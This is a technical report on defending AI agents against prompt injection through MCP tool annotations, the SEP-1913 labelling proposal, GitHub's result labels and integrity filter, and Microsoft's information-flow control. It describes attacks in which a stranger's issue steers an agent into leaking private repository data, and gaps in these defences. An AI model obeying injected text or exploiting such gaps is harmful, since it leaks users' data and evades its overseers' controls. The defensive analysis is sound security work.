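Enforcement makes agents less useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL, a research design in which a model plans the task from the user's request alone and ordinary code controls what outside text may affect. With GPT-4o mini, an older model, CaMeL cut attack success from 45% to 5% on a newly generated set of attacks, but it also cut the share of user tasks completed under attack from 70% to 32.5%. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to look for injections, let through 12.5% of the attacks, and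 the agent completed 75% of the tasks. Newer models might lose less under CaMeL, but people will soon turn off a defence that stops half of the work.

The rules in code also have to be the right ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against the user's authorization. This is sound advice, but such a check would have approved every call in the GitHub attack of May 2025, because the owner was authorized to read the private files. The article also recommends mandatory human approval for payments, data exports and destructive operations, which would have been more likely to stop the attack.

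The two sides disagree more about how much failure is tolerable than about the facts. For an agent that summarises restaurant reviews, an attack success rate of 1% may be a nuisance. For one that can empty an account, repeated attempts at that rate make a successful attack nearly certain, which justifies a limit enforced in code even if it makes the agent much less convenient. The case for enforcement is therefore strongest where an action is harmful or hard to undo and a simple rule can describe it, such as a ban on payments to new recipients once the agent has read a stranger's text. Such a rule would not stop a fake review from steering the agent to the worse of two restaurants it was allowed to book.

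## MCP tool annotations and the proposal to label results

To block payments after an agent has read a stranger's text, a host must identify which tools make payments and which results contain strangers' text. Since its revision of 26 March 2025, MCP has offered some help with the tools by letting a server attach annotations to each tool's definition. The client receives these annotations with the tool's name and description, before any call. SEP-1913, proposed in November 2025, would also add labels to results.

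### Four hints and their defaults

Apart from a display title, MCP defines four true-or-false annotations. According to the guide *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025, last updated October 2026), the July 2026 revision has the same four with the same defaults. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, pairs each annotation with a decision a client could base on it.

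| Hint | Default | Meaning if true | What a client could do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | The tool changes nothing | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | true | The tool may delete or overwrite data | Warn the user before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | false | Repeating the same call has no further effect | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | true | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | Check the output for untrusted content |

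Each hint defaults to its most cautious value. If a server leaves out all four hints, a client that follows the specification has to assume that the tool may destroy data, isn't safe to retry and reaches the outside world. At worst, then, a forgotten hint makes the user see an unnecessary dialog.

`openWorldHint` is the annotation most relevant to returned text. The other three help a client decide whether to make or repeat a call, while this one also indicates whether the output could contain text written by a stranger. A web search is open-world, for example, while a search of the assistant's local memory is not. A read-only tool can also be open-world. Nuri maintains a server for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, and warns that its read-only tools can return logs containing an attacker's text.

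`openWorldHint` is a crude label for text, though. A server sets it once per tool, so a mail search has the same value whether it finds a colleague's message or a stranger's. Developers also disagree about what counts as outside. Nuri marks a tool that lists software on a Kubernetes cluster as open-world, but cites OpenAI's rule that a private workspace isn't open-world merely because someone else hosts it. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) points out that the hint covers both reading untrusted text and sending data out. These are separate parts of the lethal trifecta, and a host can't keep them apart using one hint that covers both.

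### What use is a flag that nobody can trust?

Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the original proposal for annotations. During the review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer answered that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

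As a compromise, the specification defines all the annotations as hints, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

Hosmer's answer fits the cautious defaults. A client that follows them should already assume that a tool is destructive, so it learns nothing new when an untrusted server labels the tool that way. Believing a read-only label from the same server would be risky. The client therefore loses nothing by ignoring both labels.

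The compromise doesn't settle which servers are trusted. Hungerford and colleagues report that most clients treat any installed server as trusted. These clients therefore give the same weight to hints from an employer's internal server as to hints from a server the user just found on the internet.

### How servers and clients use the hints

Many servers don't set the hints. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry in July 2026. Of these tools, 74% had at least one hint, but one publisher had supplied 45% of all the tools and set all four hints on every one. Among the other publishers' tools, 47.2% had no hints. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5%.

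Servers often set `destructiveHint` on tools they also mark as read-only, where it has no meaning. Trofimov and Novikov found that only 12.9% of tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1% were marked as potentially destructive.

Annotation coverage may improve, because Anthropic's connector directory and OpenAI's plugin review now require annotations before they list a server. Nuri adds that such directories reject servers whose annotations don't match their tools. This provides some outside checking of annotations, which the protocol lacks.

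Clients are also inconsistent. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced what 41 open-source hosts and agent libraries do by default when a model calls an ordinary MCP tool. In 39 of them, marking the tool as destructive made no difference. Seven of those 39 ask the user before ordinary calls anyway, and the other 32 have no approval step.

Most of the clients in Nuri's guide act on `readOnlyHint`, which seems more encouraging, but the guide covers a handful of well-known products, including closed ones, and counts optional modes. The agent Goose, for instance, uses the hint in its "Smart Approve" mode, but Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default setup. Only one client in Nuri's comparison, VS Code, uses `openWorldHint` to have the user review returned text, and only if the server has explicitly set the hint to true. This reverses the cautious default,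 so VS Code doesn't ask the user to review text from an unannotated web search.

Yao and colleagues also paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 of the applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run without any enforced human approval. They calculated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application followed the defaults and asked about each tool that wasn't marked read-only or non-destructive. In the remaining pairs, the researchers classed the tool as destructive but its server had declared it safe. Some of these disagreements may be matters of opinion, because the researchers counted certain reversible actions as destructive.

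Users would also see many more dialogs. The sample included tools that an automatic filter flagged as destructive but that turned out not to be. The share of pairs in which the user would have to approve one of these tools would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who see that many needless warnings are likely to stop reading them, which would undo some of the benefit.

GitHub's server has a mode that avoids the dialogs by including only tools annotated as read-only. About 17% of users enable it, a figure Dumbris attributes to Sam Morrow of GitHub's MCP team. That is low for a free protection, although many of the other users presumably need an agent that can write. The mode doesn't limit what the agent reads, as GitLost showed.

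### SEP-1913: labels on the data

Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", after running into gaps in MCP at their own companies. Existing annotations describe a tool, but these would describe the data that passes through it. The summary that Morrow published in November 2025 and repeated in January 2026, which appears under the account name SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, lists five fields for a result:

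- `sensitiveHint`, which grades how sensitive the data is, as low, medium or high;
- `privateHint`, for private data;
- `openWorldHint`, which here applies to one result and not to the tool as a whole;
- `maliciousActivityHint`, for signs of an attack;
- `attribution`, for where the data came from.

The first two concern confidentiality, and the next two concern integrity. `attribution` could serve as the authorship field that tool results lack, if servers use it to name the content's author rather than themselves.

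Requests would also carry labels indicating what kind of data the host had already handled. This could keep a saved summary of an untrusted web page from being mistaken for the user's own notes. If the request to save the summary carried the label "open world", the notes server could store the label with the text and return both later.

A server could also label each item in a mixed result separately. Suppose a mail search finds nine messages from colleagues and one from a stranger. A single label would have to mark all ten as open-world, whereas separate labels would let the host withhold the stranger's message and pass on the rest. The host has to withhold the message before the model reads the result.

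The fields have changed since that summary. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (kapil8811) submitted a Python library for the proposal to a repository that opened in March 2026. The library keeps `attribution` and the malicious-activity hint, but describes sensitivity by type of data, such as health records, personal details, financial data and credentials. It also adds fields for the destinations of inputs and outputs and for the severity of a tool's outcome. Recording destinations would partly meet Dumbris' wish to separate reading from sending. Types of data are more informative than three grades, but they have no natural order, so a host can't rank a medical record against a password as it can rank "high" above "low".

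### Three calls under the propagation rules

SEP-1913 also has rules for combining the labels in a session. Dumbris summarises them: sensitivity can rise but never fall, a true-or-false mark stays on once any result has set it, and sources accumulate. With *s* for the session's sensitivity, *p* for any of the true-or-false marks and *A* for the set of sources, the session's labels after call *n* are

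- *s*ₙ = max(*s*ₙ₋₁, sensitivity of the new result)
- *p*ₙ = *p*ₙ₋₁ or the new result's mark
- *A*ₙ = *A*ₙ₋₁ ∪ the new result's sources

This rule works for the true-or-false marks in the November summary because true is always the more worrying value. It would be wrong for `readOnlyHint`, where a single safe tool would make the whole session look safe.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to arrange a dinner with colleagues. The assistant checks the user's calendar, looks up restaurant reviews and books a table. With invented but plausible labels in the format of the November summary, the session would develop like this:

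| Call | Labels on the result | Session labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the calendar | Medium sensitivity, private; source: calendar | Medium, private; source: calendar |
| 2. Fetch reviews | Low sensitivity, open-world; source: restaurant guide | Medium, private, open-world; sources: calendar, restaurant guide |
| 3. Book a table | Low sensitivity, open-world; source: booking service | Medium, private, open-world; sources: calendar, restaurant guide, booking service |

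The reviews have low sensitivity, but the session stays at medium because the calendar entries are still in the context. When the assistant prepares the booking, the host can attach the session's labels to the request and compare them with its policy. A policy against sending private data to open-world tools, for example, would stop the booking, or at least make the host ask the user first.

In this case the user would find the question pointless, because the booking contains only a time and the number of guests. The labels describe everything the model has read, not the particular words it is sending. The host can't reliably tell whether the request contains calendar data, so it has to assume it might. With suitable labels, the same caution would have caught the pull request in the GitHub attack of May 2025.

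The order of calls also affects how often the user must approve an action. If the user had named the date and the assistant had booked the table before opening the calendar, the policy would have allowed the booking without a confirmation dialog. An assistant could therefore avoid some dialogs by reading private data as late as possible. Overly cautious labels can cause unnecessary dialogs. If one server marks all its results as highly sensitive, the mark stays for the rest of the session, and the user may have to approve every later message to the outside world.

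### Rival proposals and a slow review

In March 2026 Hungerford and colleagues listed four proposals besides SEP-1913 for annotations or related features. SEP-1984 would add a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces, while the other three would each add a single hint: `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`. A separate discussion that month produced suggestions for `sensitiveHint` for tools that handle sensitive data, `egressHint` for tools that can send data out, and `reversibleHint` for tools whose effects the user can undo. Outside MCP, WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to an agent, has a hint that output may contain untrusted content, as Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface* documents.

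Morrow's other proposal, SEP-1862, deals with tools whose behaviour depends on their arguments. A `manage_files` tool that can both read and delete must be marked destructive, even for calls that only read. Under SEP-1862, the client could send the server the arguments before the call and get back annotations for that use. The two proposals complement each other, since the server can describe a planned action in advance but often can't describe the text it will return until it has fetched it.

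The Tool Annotations Interest Group is meant to bring the proposals together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, names Morrow and Reichel, who wrote SEP-1913, as facilitators, so they lead the group that compares their own proposal with the competing ones. Other members come from Microsoft, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. The group can only make recommendations, and the charter leaves open whether results should have annotations at all.

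A proposal passes from draft through review to acceptance, and becomes final once the specification text, a reference implementation and a conformance test are complete. The charter listed SEP-1913 as a draft, and Nuri's guide still described it as a draft on 23 October 2026, when no competing proposal had been accepted either. On 26 November it was not on the Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals. Its age alone doesn't explain the delay, because SEP-1865, which lets servers supply interactive user interfaces, dates from the same month and is already final.

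Part of the reason is that MCP's users want different things. According to Hungerford and colleagues, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to run their agents in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access, while large companies want more annotations than MCP has. Another reason, Dumbris argues, is that server developers don't bother with annotations because most clients ignore them, and client developers don't build features on them because most servers leave them out. Meanwhile, GitHub has started to label some of its own server's results without waiting for a standard.

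### If the server lies

The main objection to SEP-1913 is that a server that falsely labels a tool read-only can just as easily label its results harmless. Spahr-Summers asked about the same problem in the first review. The developer gyorgy argues in *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* that both of Morrow's proposals let honest servers express more but do nothing to expose dishonest ones. On this view, security comes instead from sandboxes, network rules, independent scanners, and the host's choice of servers.

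This is correct about dishonest servers, but they are not the main source of the problem SEP-1913 addresses. In both GitHub attacks, the server was honest and had no reason to mislabel the stranger's issue or the private files. An honest server may still get a label wrong, and the study by Yao and colleagues, which found tools wrongly declared safe, suggests that this happens regularly. Careless developers' wrong labels are easier to tolerate than an attacker's, because an attacker puts them where they do the most harm.

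Hosts can also give more weight to labels from servers they know. A company that runs its own servers behind a login could use their labels to decide which calls need approval, and treat an unknown server's labels as information at most. Hungerford and colleagues call this "graduated trust" and concede that few clients offer it. A cautious host could go further and use an unknown server's labels only to add restrictions. False labels would then gain the server nothing, as long as the host treated unlabelled results as untrusted.

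A policy can also use information that doesn't come from the labels. The host can track which servers it has connected and which tools have run, and an administrator can mark a particular tool as one that sends data out. A false label does less damage if the policy lets this information override it.

The maintainers distinguish hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. If a proposal is useful only when the label is true, they consider it a request for a contract, which belongs in access controls, the transport layer or the software that runs the tool. For instance, to guarantee that a tool can't send data out, a developer should block its network access rather than rely on a true-or-false label.

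SEP-1913's labels can work as hints or as contracts, depending on how a host uses them. If the host uses `privateHint` to add a check before data leaves, a missing label leaves the user no worse off than today, so the field works as a hint. If the host skips its usual confirmation because a result is labeled low-sensitivity, it is treating a hint as a contract, because the user's safety then depends on the label being correct.

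A developer can make a server enforce its own annotations, as Nuri's Kubernetes server does. In read-only mode, it offers only the tools annotated as read-only, which were 15 out of 23 in Nuri's test. The agent can't call the others through that server, even if text it has read persuades it to try. But one read-only tool in the default configuration returns the user's access credentials, and an agent that can also run shell commands could use them to make the changes that read-only mode blocks. That tool is annotated correctly, since it changes nothing, but none of MCP's four hints can mark its output as secret.

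## How GitHub labels and filters what its tools return

Since May 2026, GitHub's MCP server has been able to attach its own labels to results, showing whether an outsider could have written the text and whether the public may read it. GitHub added the labels with Microsoft, and users have to switch them on in the server's configuration, according to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product at the centre of GitLost, also has a filter that removes some people's text before the model reads it.

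### Two marks on each result

In the code that GitHub merged in May, the label goes into the `_meta` field of a tool result. An issue from a private repository would carry this one:

```json
{
  "_meta": {
    "ifc": { "integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "private" }
  }
}
```

The key `ifc` stands for information flow control, a branch of computer security that deals with where data came from and where it may go. The server only attaches the label, and a separate program has to act on it. *Package ifc*, the public documentation on pkg.go.dev for this part of the server's code, gives a rule for each type of result and usually the reason for it. Several reasons involve push access, the right to change a repository's files directly.

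| Result | Integrity | Confidentiality | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | Untrusted | Same as the repository | Attackers can control what issues contain |
| Files in a public repository | Untrusted | Public | Anyone can contribute text through a pull request |
| Files in a private repository | Trusted | Private | Only collaborators can make changes |
| Workflow logs | Untrusted | Same as the repository | Logs repeat text from pull requests and downloaded software |
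| Releases | Trusted | Same as the repository, but private if any release is a draft | Only people with push access publish releases or see drafts |
| List of collaborators | Trusted | Private | GitHub maintains the list, and viewing it requires push access |
| Security alerts | Untrusted | Private | Alerts quote suspect code and leaked secrets, and only users with a security role may read them |
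| The user's own profile | Trusted | Private | GitHub maintains the data, which include details missing from the public profile |

Who may read a result depends on more than the repository's visibility. Anyone can read the code in a public repository, but not its draft releases, list of collaborators or security alerts. A server that labelled everything from a public repository as public would mislabel all three.

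The integrity label depends on the type of result and, for files, on the repository, but never on who wrote the item. An issue from the project's owner is labeled "untrusted", the same as a stranger's, even though GitHub records who opened each one. This keeps hosts from trusting a stranger's text just because GitHub's server delivered it, but it also means they can't use the label to tell a maintainer's request from an outsider's.

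### Why a list gets one label

A search can return issues from several repositories, some public and some private. The server puts one label on the whole result, and a single private issue makes that label private. If *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the sets of people who may read each item, the people who may read the whole result are

*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

Everybody may read a public item, so adding one to the list doesn't change *R*.

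Suppose a search returns nine public issues and a private one about an unannounced product. The host gives all ten to the model in one block of text. If the model writes a public comment, it might paraphrase something from the private issue, and the host can't reliably detect that. The program that enforces the labels makes a single decision about whether to allow the comment, so it needs a label strict enough for everything in the block.

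Labeling each item in a result separately could do harm here, according to pkg.go.dev, because a host might release a "public" issue that had arrived alongside private data. Separate labels would be useful if the enforcing program could split a result and send its items to different places, for example in the mail search with one stranger's message among ten.

The joint label is somewhat inconvenient, since one private match can stop an agent from posting about nine public ones. Users can avoid this by limiting the search to public repositories.

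### Private data labelled as public

GitHub's developers chose several wrong labels in the first weeks, even though GitHub knows its own data better than anyone else. Each wrong label would have marked private data as public.

One of these labels almost certainly reached users. pkg.go.dev has two pages titled *ifc* (2026), one for version 1.0.4 of the server and one for version 1.0.5.

| Version | Published | Confidentiality values | Label rules | Stated confidentiality of the user's profile |
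|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.4 | 11 May 2026 | Public | 1 (the profile) | None |
| 1.0.5 | 18 May 2026 | Public, private | 4 | None |
| 1.3.0 | By mid-June 2026 | Public, private | 17 | Private |

The profile's label was very probably public in version 1.0.4. "Public" was the only confidentiality value the developers had defined, and the function that produced the label took no input, so it couldn't have named the user as the only permitted reader. By version 1.3.0 the label was private because, according to the documentation, the result includes the number of the user's private repositories and private gists (small shared files). The change could have come in version 1.0.5 or later. GitHub was already on version 1.4.0 by 17 June, so the rules may have changed again.

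The possible leak was small: an agent could have published a few numbers at most. But the mistake is easy to repeat. A tool that returns a user's profile sounds as if it returns public data, and most of the fields probably are public. To label its output correctly, a developer has to check every field, and check again whenever someone adds one.

GitHub's developers corrected three other mistakes before release. The first affected searches that returned both public and private issues. *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) originally labelled these mixed results as public, so one public match would have made a list of private issues count as public. A test in the same change confirmed this behaviour as correct. GitHub's automated reviewer raised three other problems, and a human colleague noticed this one.

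Terminology may have contributed to the mistake. The draft called its rule a "join", or least upper bound. Microsoft uses "least upper bound" for the restrictive rule, while GitHub's documentation now calls that rule a "meet", or greatest lower bound. Either name can be correct, depending on whether the scale has the widest or the narrowest audience at the top.

Searches for repositories had a similar problem. According to commit notes in *Add ifc label for issue_read tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026), the original plan was to label these results public even when they included private repositories, because the caller could already access every match. But the label has to record what everyone may read, and a user's right to read a private repository doesn't make its name and description public.

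The third mistake was in handling failed lookups. To label a file, the server first looks up whether its GitHub repository is private. In the first draft of *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026), the server would have labelled the file "public" if this lookup failed. The corrected version returns the file without a label, since the developer regarded labels as "best-effort metadata, not security gating yet". This is safe only if the host is cautious about unlabelled results. Microsoft's Agent Framework, however, treats a tool that its developer forgot to label as trusted and public, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026).

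The documentation also still includes the collaborator list in its description of the general label for repository metadata, although that list now has its own, stricter rule. A developer who relied on this description could use the general function and wrongly label a public project's collaborator list as public.

These mistakes suggest that a new server's labels need a review by someone who didn't write them.

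### Who wrote the files in a private repository?

The rule that private files are trusted works only if whoever adds a file wrote it or at least checked it. Suppose a support team saves customers' emails in a private repository so that developers can reproduce bugs. The server labels the emails trusted because a collaborator added them, even though customers wrote them. The same happens with a saved web page or with data that a script imports every night.

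Copying can even raise a text's integrity label. An open-source library's introduction is labeled untrusted when an agent reads it in the library's public repository, but trusted once a collaborator copies the library into a private project. The function that chooses the label doesn't account for where the text came from, because its only input is whether the repository is private.

GitHub makes a similar assumption about releases. Only people with push access can publish them, but release notes that list changes by title repeat whatever titles outsiders gave their pull requests.

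GitHub accepts this risk for a practical reason. If private files were untrusted, an agent working on a company's own code would count as exposed to untrusted text as soon as it opened a file, and the label would no longer distinguish anything. Microsoft wants an agent that works only on private repositories to finish its task without interruptions. That is reasonable for code the team wrote itself, but for repositories full of imported text, a host could let an administrator override the label.

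### Are issues in private repositories trusted?

Microsoft describes the labels more simply than GitHub does. It says files and issues from public repositories are "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories are "private" and "trusted". This is correct for files, but GitHub's documentation says the integrity label for issues is always "untrusted", even in private repositories.

The evidence favours GitHub's version. A test by gokhanarkan for the tool that reads a single issue checks that comments from a private repository are untrusted. The example code in Microsoft's other post also treats every issue as untrusted, and only an issue's confidentiality depends on the repository. The sentence in the first post probably merges two rules into one. It does fit GitHub Agentic Workflows, which the post says make "similar choices" and whose filter treats everything in a private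 repository as approved.

Suppose a company's website turns each customer complaint into an issue in a private repository. Under GitHub's rule, the complaint is untrusted, so the host can restrict what an agent does after reading it. A developer who relied on Microsoft's description would expect the complaint to be trusted, and might not plan for the restriction or might mistake it for a bug and remove it.

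### From lockdown mode to five levels

Even if the host ignores labels, filtering out text before the model reads it still works. GitHub began with a simple filter called lockdown mode, which it added to its MCP server in December 2025 (GitHub, 2025). In public repositories, this mode hides text written by anyone without push access. An agent that requests an issue opened by such a user gets an error, and an agent that requests an issue's comments gets only those written by people with push access.

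The same release removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden parts of code blocks from issues and pull requests. This gives developers a testable version of MCP's rule that servers must sanitize their outputs. They can check that text a human reader wouldn't see is removed, though visible instructions remain.

GitHub Agentic Workflows has a graded version called integrity filtering. GitHub defines five levels, from highest to lowest:

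| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and changes that are part of the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from within a public repository; everything in private repositories; trusted bots |
| Unapproved | Text by people who have contributed before or are making their first contribution to the project |
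| None | Everything else, including text by people with no history on GitHub |
| Blocked | Text by users whom the maintainers have blocked |

The person who sets up a workflow chooses a minimum level, and the agent sees only items at or above it. The default is "approved" in public repositories. Private repositories have no filter by default. Setting the minimum to "approved" there would change little, because nearly everything in them already has that level.

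To compute an item's level, the filter starts with a base level from the table and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the block list, the level is blocked.
2. If a maintainer has given the item a refusal label, such as "do-not-automate", the level is none.
3. If the author is on a list of trusted users, or the item has an approval label, the level is the higher of the base level and approved.
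4. Otherwise the base level stands.

(The labels in these rules are the coloured tags that maintainers put on GitHub issues, not the security labels above.) Maintainers can also turn on a feature that lets reactions change a comment's level. A thumbs-up from an approved user raises the comment to "approved", a thumbs-down lowers it to "none", and the thumbs-down takes precedence if a comment has both.

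GitHub's two systems treat merged text differently. The MCP server labels a file on the main branch of a public project as untrusted, because an outsider may have written it. The filter gives the same file its highest trust level, because a maintainer accepted it. Both rules are defensible, but the filter relies on the maintainer's review, and a reviewer who checks whether a change works may not consider how a model would read a sentence in the manual.

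The filter and the server's labels also differ on bots. The filter goes by author, so it treats text by Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, as approved. According to GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, workflow authors can add to the built-in list of trusted bots but not remove entries from it. The server's labels treat Dependabot's alerts as untrusted because they contain text from outside advisories.

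GitHub Next acknowledges that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter still treats everything posted from it as approved.

### One issue on its way to the agent

The filter runs in a gateway between the agent and GitHub's MCP server. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the gateway runs in a separate container from the agent and is the only component with credentials for the servers. The agent therefore can't bypass the filter by contacting GitHub's server directly.

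Suppose a first-time GitHub user reports a crash in a public project. A workflow with the default minimum of "approved" sorts the project's new issues every night.

1. The agent asks for the open issues. The gateway passes the request to GitHub's server, which returns all of them.
2. A part of the gateway called the guard examines each issue. The new author has no history and the issue has no approval label, so its level is none.
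3. A second part, the reference monitor, compares this level with the minimum. The gateway removes the issue from the result and records the tool, the author and the reason in a log.
4. The agent receives the remaining issues and sorts them.
5. The next morning a maintainer reads the report and adds the label "human-reviewed", which the workflow accepts as approval. The issue's level rises to approved, and the agent sees it that night.

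Until step 5, the model never reads the issue, so nothing written in it can influence the agent. The filter can guarantee this, which training can't, but only for text it rates too low to pass, and so far only for GitHub's own content. The agent also misses information about the project, so if its task were to report whether anyone had seen a crash, it could wrongly answer no.

Only the guard contains logic specific to GitHub. The reference monitor treats levels as sets of tags and checks whether an item has all the tags that the agent's minimum requires. According to GitHub Next, filtering another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, would require a new guard but not a new monitor.

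Some workflows run ordinary commands before the agent starts, and a separate proxy filters what those commands fetch from GitHub. GitHub says this proxy applies the minimum level but not the lists of blocked and trusted users or the approval and refusal labels. The commands can therefore receive text that the gateway would withhold from the agent, so workflow authors should be careful about including it in the agent's instructions.

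### What the filter removed

GitHub uses the workflows in the repository where it develops them, and an automated workflow there reports what the filter removed. Two of these reports, from 19 March and 1 April, give a rough idea of how much it removes. Both are titled *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026).

| | 19 March | 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered events | 1,543 | 439 |
| Workflow runs affected | 52 | 13 |
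| Events from listing issues | 1,132 (73%) | 341 (78%) |
| Workflow with the most events | Auto-Triage Issues (616) | Auto-Triage Issues (235) |
| Second | AI Moderator (615) | Issue Triage Agent (80) |
| Events also tagged "unapproved" | 210 (14%) | 97 (22%) |

Each report nominally covers a week, but 1,473 of the March events happened on one day, and all the April report's events happened on two days. The reports don't support a weekly average or a trend.

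The number of events is also much higher than the number of issues, because the filter records an event each time an agent's request turns up an item below the minimum. One unapproved issue therefore adds to the count on every run. The April report names two issues that appeared in nearly every run of certain workflows.

Both reports count the items the filter removed, but neither shows how many contained an injection, so the counts don't measure how many attacks it prevented. The April report notes that the people whose content was removed weren't necessarily misbehaving, and that most were probably just reporting bugs. In March, the filter also removed five results from the tool that returns the user's own profile, which strangers can't edit.

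The workflows with the most events were those that exist to handle strangers' text. A moderation agent with a minimum of "approved" can't see the comments it is supposed to judge. For triage, GitHub Next suggests lowering the minimum to "unapproved", which admits contributors but excludes newcomers. The counts suggest that this would have helped only a little. GitHub's levels are cumulative, so an unapproved item should carry the tags for both "none" and "unapproved", and only 14% of the March events and 22% of the April ones had both. The remaining items came from people below that level, and the agents would still not have seen them. (The April report takes the second tag to mean that someone had reviewed the item and rejected it, but that doesn't match GitHub's definition of the level.)

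A maintainer could approve each issue by hand, but reading new issues is much of the work that a triage agent is meant to save. One of GitHub Next's sample configurations accepts the label "triaged" as approval, which works for an agent that fixes bugs after triage but not for the agent doing the triage.

The March report recommends considering blanket permission for the triage workflows to read lists of issues. This would get them working again by switching off the filter where strangers' text is most common. It is sensible only if the agent can do very little with what it reads. GitHub recommends the minimum "none" for tasks such as spam detection, provided that someone reviews the agent's output before it is applied. For triage, a maintainer could let the agent read everything but only pick from a fixed list of labels, with no access to private repositories and no permission to comment.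 An injected instruction could then cause a wrong label, which a maintainer can quickly correct.

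## Microsoft's system for tracking labels through an agent

Microsoft's system lets an agent read text from strangers, then restricts what the agent may do. This suits agents whose job is to read such text, which GitHub's filter would keep from them. The system uses information-flow control, which means labeling every piece of data, carrying the labels over to whatever the agent derives from it, and checking the labels before each tool call. Ordinary code makes the check, so the outcome doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

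### Combining labels

Every item has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a word such as "public" or a list of the people who may read the item. When the agent derives an item *z* from *x* and *y*, its integrity *I* and its permitted readers *R* are

- *I*(*z*) = untrusted if *I*(*x*) or *I*(*y*) is untrusted, and trusted otherwise
- *R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

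GitHub's server applies the second rule to a list of search results, and Microsoft extends it to everything the agent writes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft paper behind the system, expresses both rules as one formula, ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), where *z* is the result of combining sources *x* and *y*. The ⊔, read "join", gives the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both sources. An integrity label can also be the set of people who could have written the item. These sets combine by union, so mixing sources increases the number of people who may have tampered with the result. Mixing also reduces the number of people who may read it.

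Microsoft's example is an office assistant. Alex asks it to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the assistant has read both messages, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The assistant therefore can't send Marco a reply without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, the readers of the reply would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the assistant could have sent it. The calculation doesn't depend on the reply's content, so even a "thanks" to Marco would need approval.

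### When an action may go ahead

Costa and colleagues define two basic policies. The integrity policy lets an agent take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. The confidentiality policy lets it send data *d* to recipients *Q* only if every recipient is a permitted reader (*Q* ⊆ *R*(*d*)). A developer can require both policies for a message or accept either one.

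| What the model has read | Recipients | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only trusted text | All may read the data | Send | Send |
| Only trusted text | Some may not | Stop | Send |
| Some untrusted text | All may read the data | Stop | Send |
| Some untrusted text | Some may not | Stop | Stop |

The looser combination, known as robust declassification, lets a user share a confidential report with a new supplier because the agent has read no untrusted content that could have prompted the sharing. In the GitHub attack of May 2025, an agent posted in public after reading both a stranger's issue and a private repository. Robust declassification blocks such a post.

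It may not stop the leak to Marco, though. Microsoft doesn't give integrity labels for the two emails. If mail from colleagues counts as trusted, the second row of the table applies and the assistant may send Marco the figures. Preventing an honest mistake like this requires applying the confidentiality policy on its own, which means asking the user more questions.

### Labels and policies inside MCP messages

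Microsoft puts labels in the `_meta` field of both tool calls and tool results. A simplified version of its example, in which an agent posts to a chat channel, looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "SendMessageToChannel",
  "arguments": {
    "channelId": "sales-team",
    "content": "We will announce the new model this Friday"
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": { "integrity": "untrusted", "confidentiality": "public" },
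      "$.arguments.content": {
        "integrity": "trusted",
        "confidentiality": ["alex", "priya"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

`$` stands for the whole call and `$.arguments.content` for a single argument. A part without its own label takes the label of the object that contains it, and an unlabelled container takes its label from its parts. In this example, the agent has read something untrusted, but the message comes from a trusted source that only Alex and Priya may read.

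A server can publish a policy for each tool in the `_meta` field of the tool's definition. The policy is a short program that returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". Microsoft's policy for this tool works as follows:

1. If the agent made the call in a trusted context, allow it. In the example it didn't, so the check continues.
2. Fetch the channel's current members from the server and compare them with the readers of the message.
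3. If every member is a permitted reader, allow the call.
4. Otherwise ask the user, and list the members who would gain access.

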